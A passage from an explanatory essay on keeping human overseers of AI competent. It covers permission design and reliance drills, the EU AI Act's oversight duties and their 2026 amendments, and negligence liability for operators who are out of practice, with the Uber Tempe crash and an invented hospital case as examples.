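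Pauses like these work only if they are rare enough for people to take them seriously. A user who spends half an hour a day on permission requests has nine seconds for each if there are 200, but three minutes for each if the agent asks about only the ten most important. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations set out in advance what an agent may do without asking. The agent would finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, and ordinary software would check anything that needs no judgement. Reviewing work in batches suits edits to a draft much better than payments or deletions, because the harm may already be done by the time someone reviews it.

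In their view, employers should have staff regularly work without AI, and teach them which errors to expect and how to recognise when their attention is fading. Employers should also enforce breaks, move people between AI-assisted and unaided work, and share long tasks among several people. Whoever approves the AI's output should not benefit from its approval, and employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

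Training people to notice their own fatigue is probably the weakest of these measures by itself. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. People who don't know that they have stopped checking properly won't ask for a break. Scheduled breaks and rotation don't depend on people noticing this, which Mitchell and colleagues cite as an advantage.

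They also suggest watching the records for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. This takes little effort, but the same pattern would appear if the AI had improved and people were sensibly checking less. Managers who see it therefore have good reason to run a drill, but not to discipline anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these ideas from earlier research and did not test them together. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. A developer competing for customers may therefore leave the pauses out, and an employer under pressure to save time may not ask for them.

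### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, who develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 14's design requirements apply to providers. According to the European Commission's text of the article, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Providers can build these measures into the product or identify ones for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

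The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short to reveal a skill that fades over several years.

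Neither article requires proof that overseers have kept their skills. A regulator could argue that "necessary competence" means competence today, and that a consultant who hasn't read a scan unaided for a year no longer has it. But there is no required test, interval between tests or minimum catch rate. Airline pilots and reactor operators, by contrast, must pass regular checks. A provider could recommend reliance drills as one of its oversight measures. This would give a regulator something definite to enforce, but it might make the provider's product look less attractive.

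The latest amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left both articles unchanged but relaxed a related duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Even a very good understanding of AI would not ensure that a doctor could find a bleed.

The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, as the table shows.

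| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| A model already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly |
| An older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed |

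The exemption for older systems matters for premise 3. If a private hospital bought its scan-reading software in 2025 and the design never changes significantly, these duties may never apply to it. Yet its doctors will have had longer to lose their skills than doctors at a hospital that buys new software in 2029.

Other systems fall partly or wholly outside the two articles. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, so it would not cover a system like Patriot. Aviation and machinery have their own laws, and EU officials are to add similar requirements to them. For machinery, the list of what the Commission must add includes Article 14 but not Article 26, which contains the duty to appoint competent overseers.

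Future guidelines or standards could recommend regular tests of overseers. The amended Act calls for guidelines on both articles, and European standards bodies are still writing most of the technical standards. They had published only one by October 2026, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service.

### Who is to blame when an unready operator fails

After an accident, blame often falls on the person who had the last chance to prevent it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls such an operator a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. His main example is the Uber crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

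Htin argues that people inevitably disengage when they passively watch a reliable system. That may explain why the operator's attention drifted, but it doesn't excuse streaming a television show when Uber had banned phones. She had the skill to stop the car. Uber was also at fault for failing to supervise her.

The junior doctor in the invented hospital has a much better defence. She looked at the scan, doubted the software and phoned for help. Trying harder that night could not have made up for years of missing practice, and it is unfair to blame people for failing at something they were never able to do. The consultant's defence is less clear, because she knew she was out of practice and could have said so. But the hospital drew up the rota and could just as easily have found out that she was out of practice.

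A reasonable rule is to hold people responsible for what they control. Operators control whether they try to pay attention and whether they admit that they are out of practice. Employers control training, staffing and the time allowed for each decision, and developers control what the system shows its overseer. Some operators face blame whatever they decide. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is hurt, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

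Htin wants negligence law to put more of the responsibility on employers and developers. He starts from a formula that US courts sometimes use, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose that training would cost a hospital $60,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a fatal miss from 5 to 2 per cent, and that a court values the loss at $5 million. The training would prevent an expected loss of $150,000 a year, so the hospital would be negligent not to provide it. Htin would make a hospital liable if it gave staff no simulation training for the times when its diagnostic AI fails. This is his proposal for what the law should be, not a description of what courts already do.

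Using the formula requires an estimate of P, which a hospital can't make well if it has never tested its doctors. It may prefer not to know, because if a drill shows a catch rate of 40 per cent, a future victim's lawyer can use the result as evidence that the hospital knew of the danger. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the failure to test as a fault in itself. Lawmakers could protect organisations that test their staff and act on the results. Htin cites a Texas law that already protects developers who follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

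Courts can punish companies as well as operators, but the penalty may be small and late. In September 2026, a Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed all 116 people on board, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). The fine was €225,000, the maximum according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). That is less than €2,000 for each person killed. The case did not concern AI, but a fine of that size would give a company little financial reason to pay for years of training.

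Insurers could act sooner, before a patient dies. Htin points out, as do Hunter and colleagues, that lower premiums can reward companies for managing risk well. An insurer could ask a hospital for its latest drill results before setting its premium.
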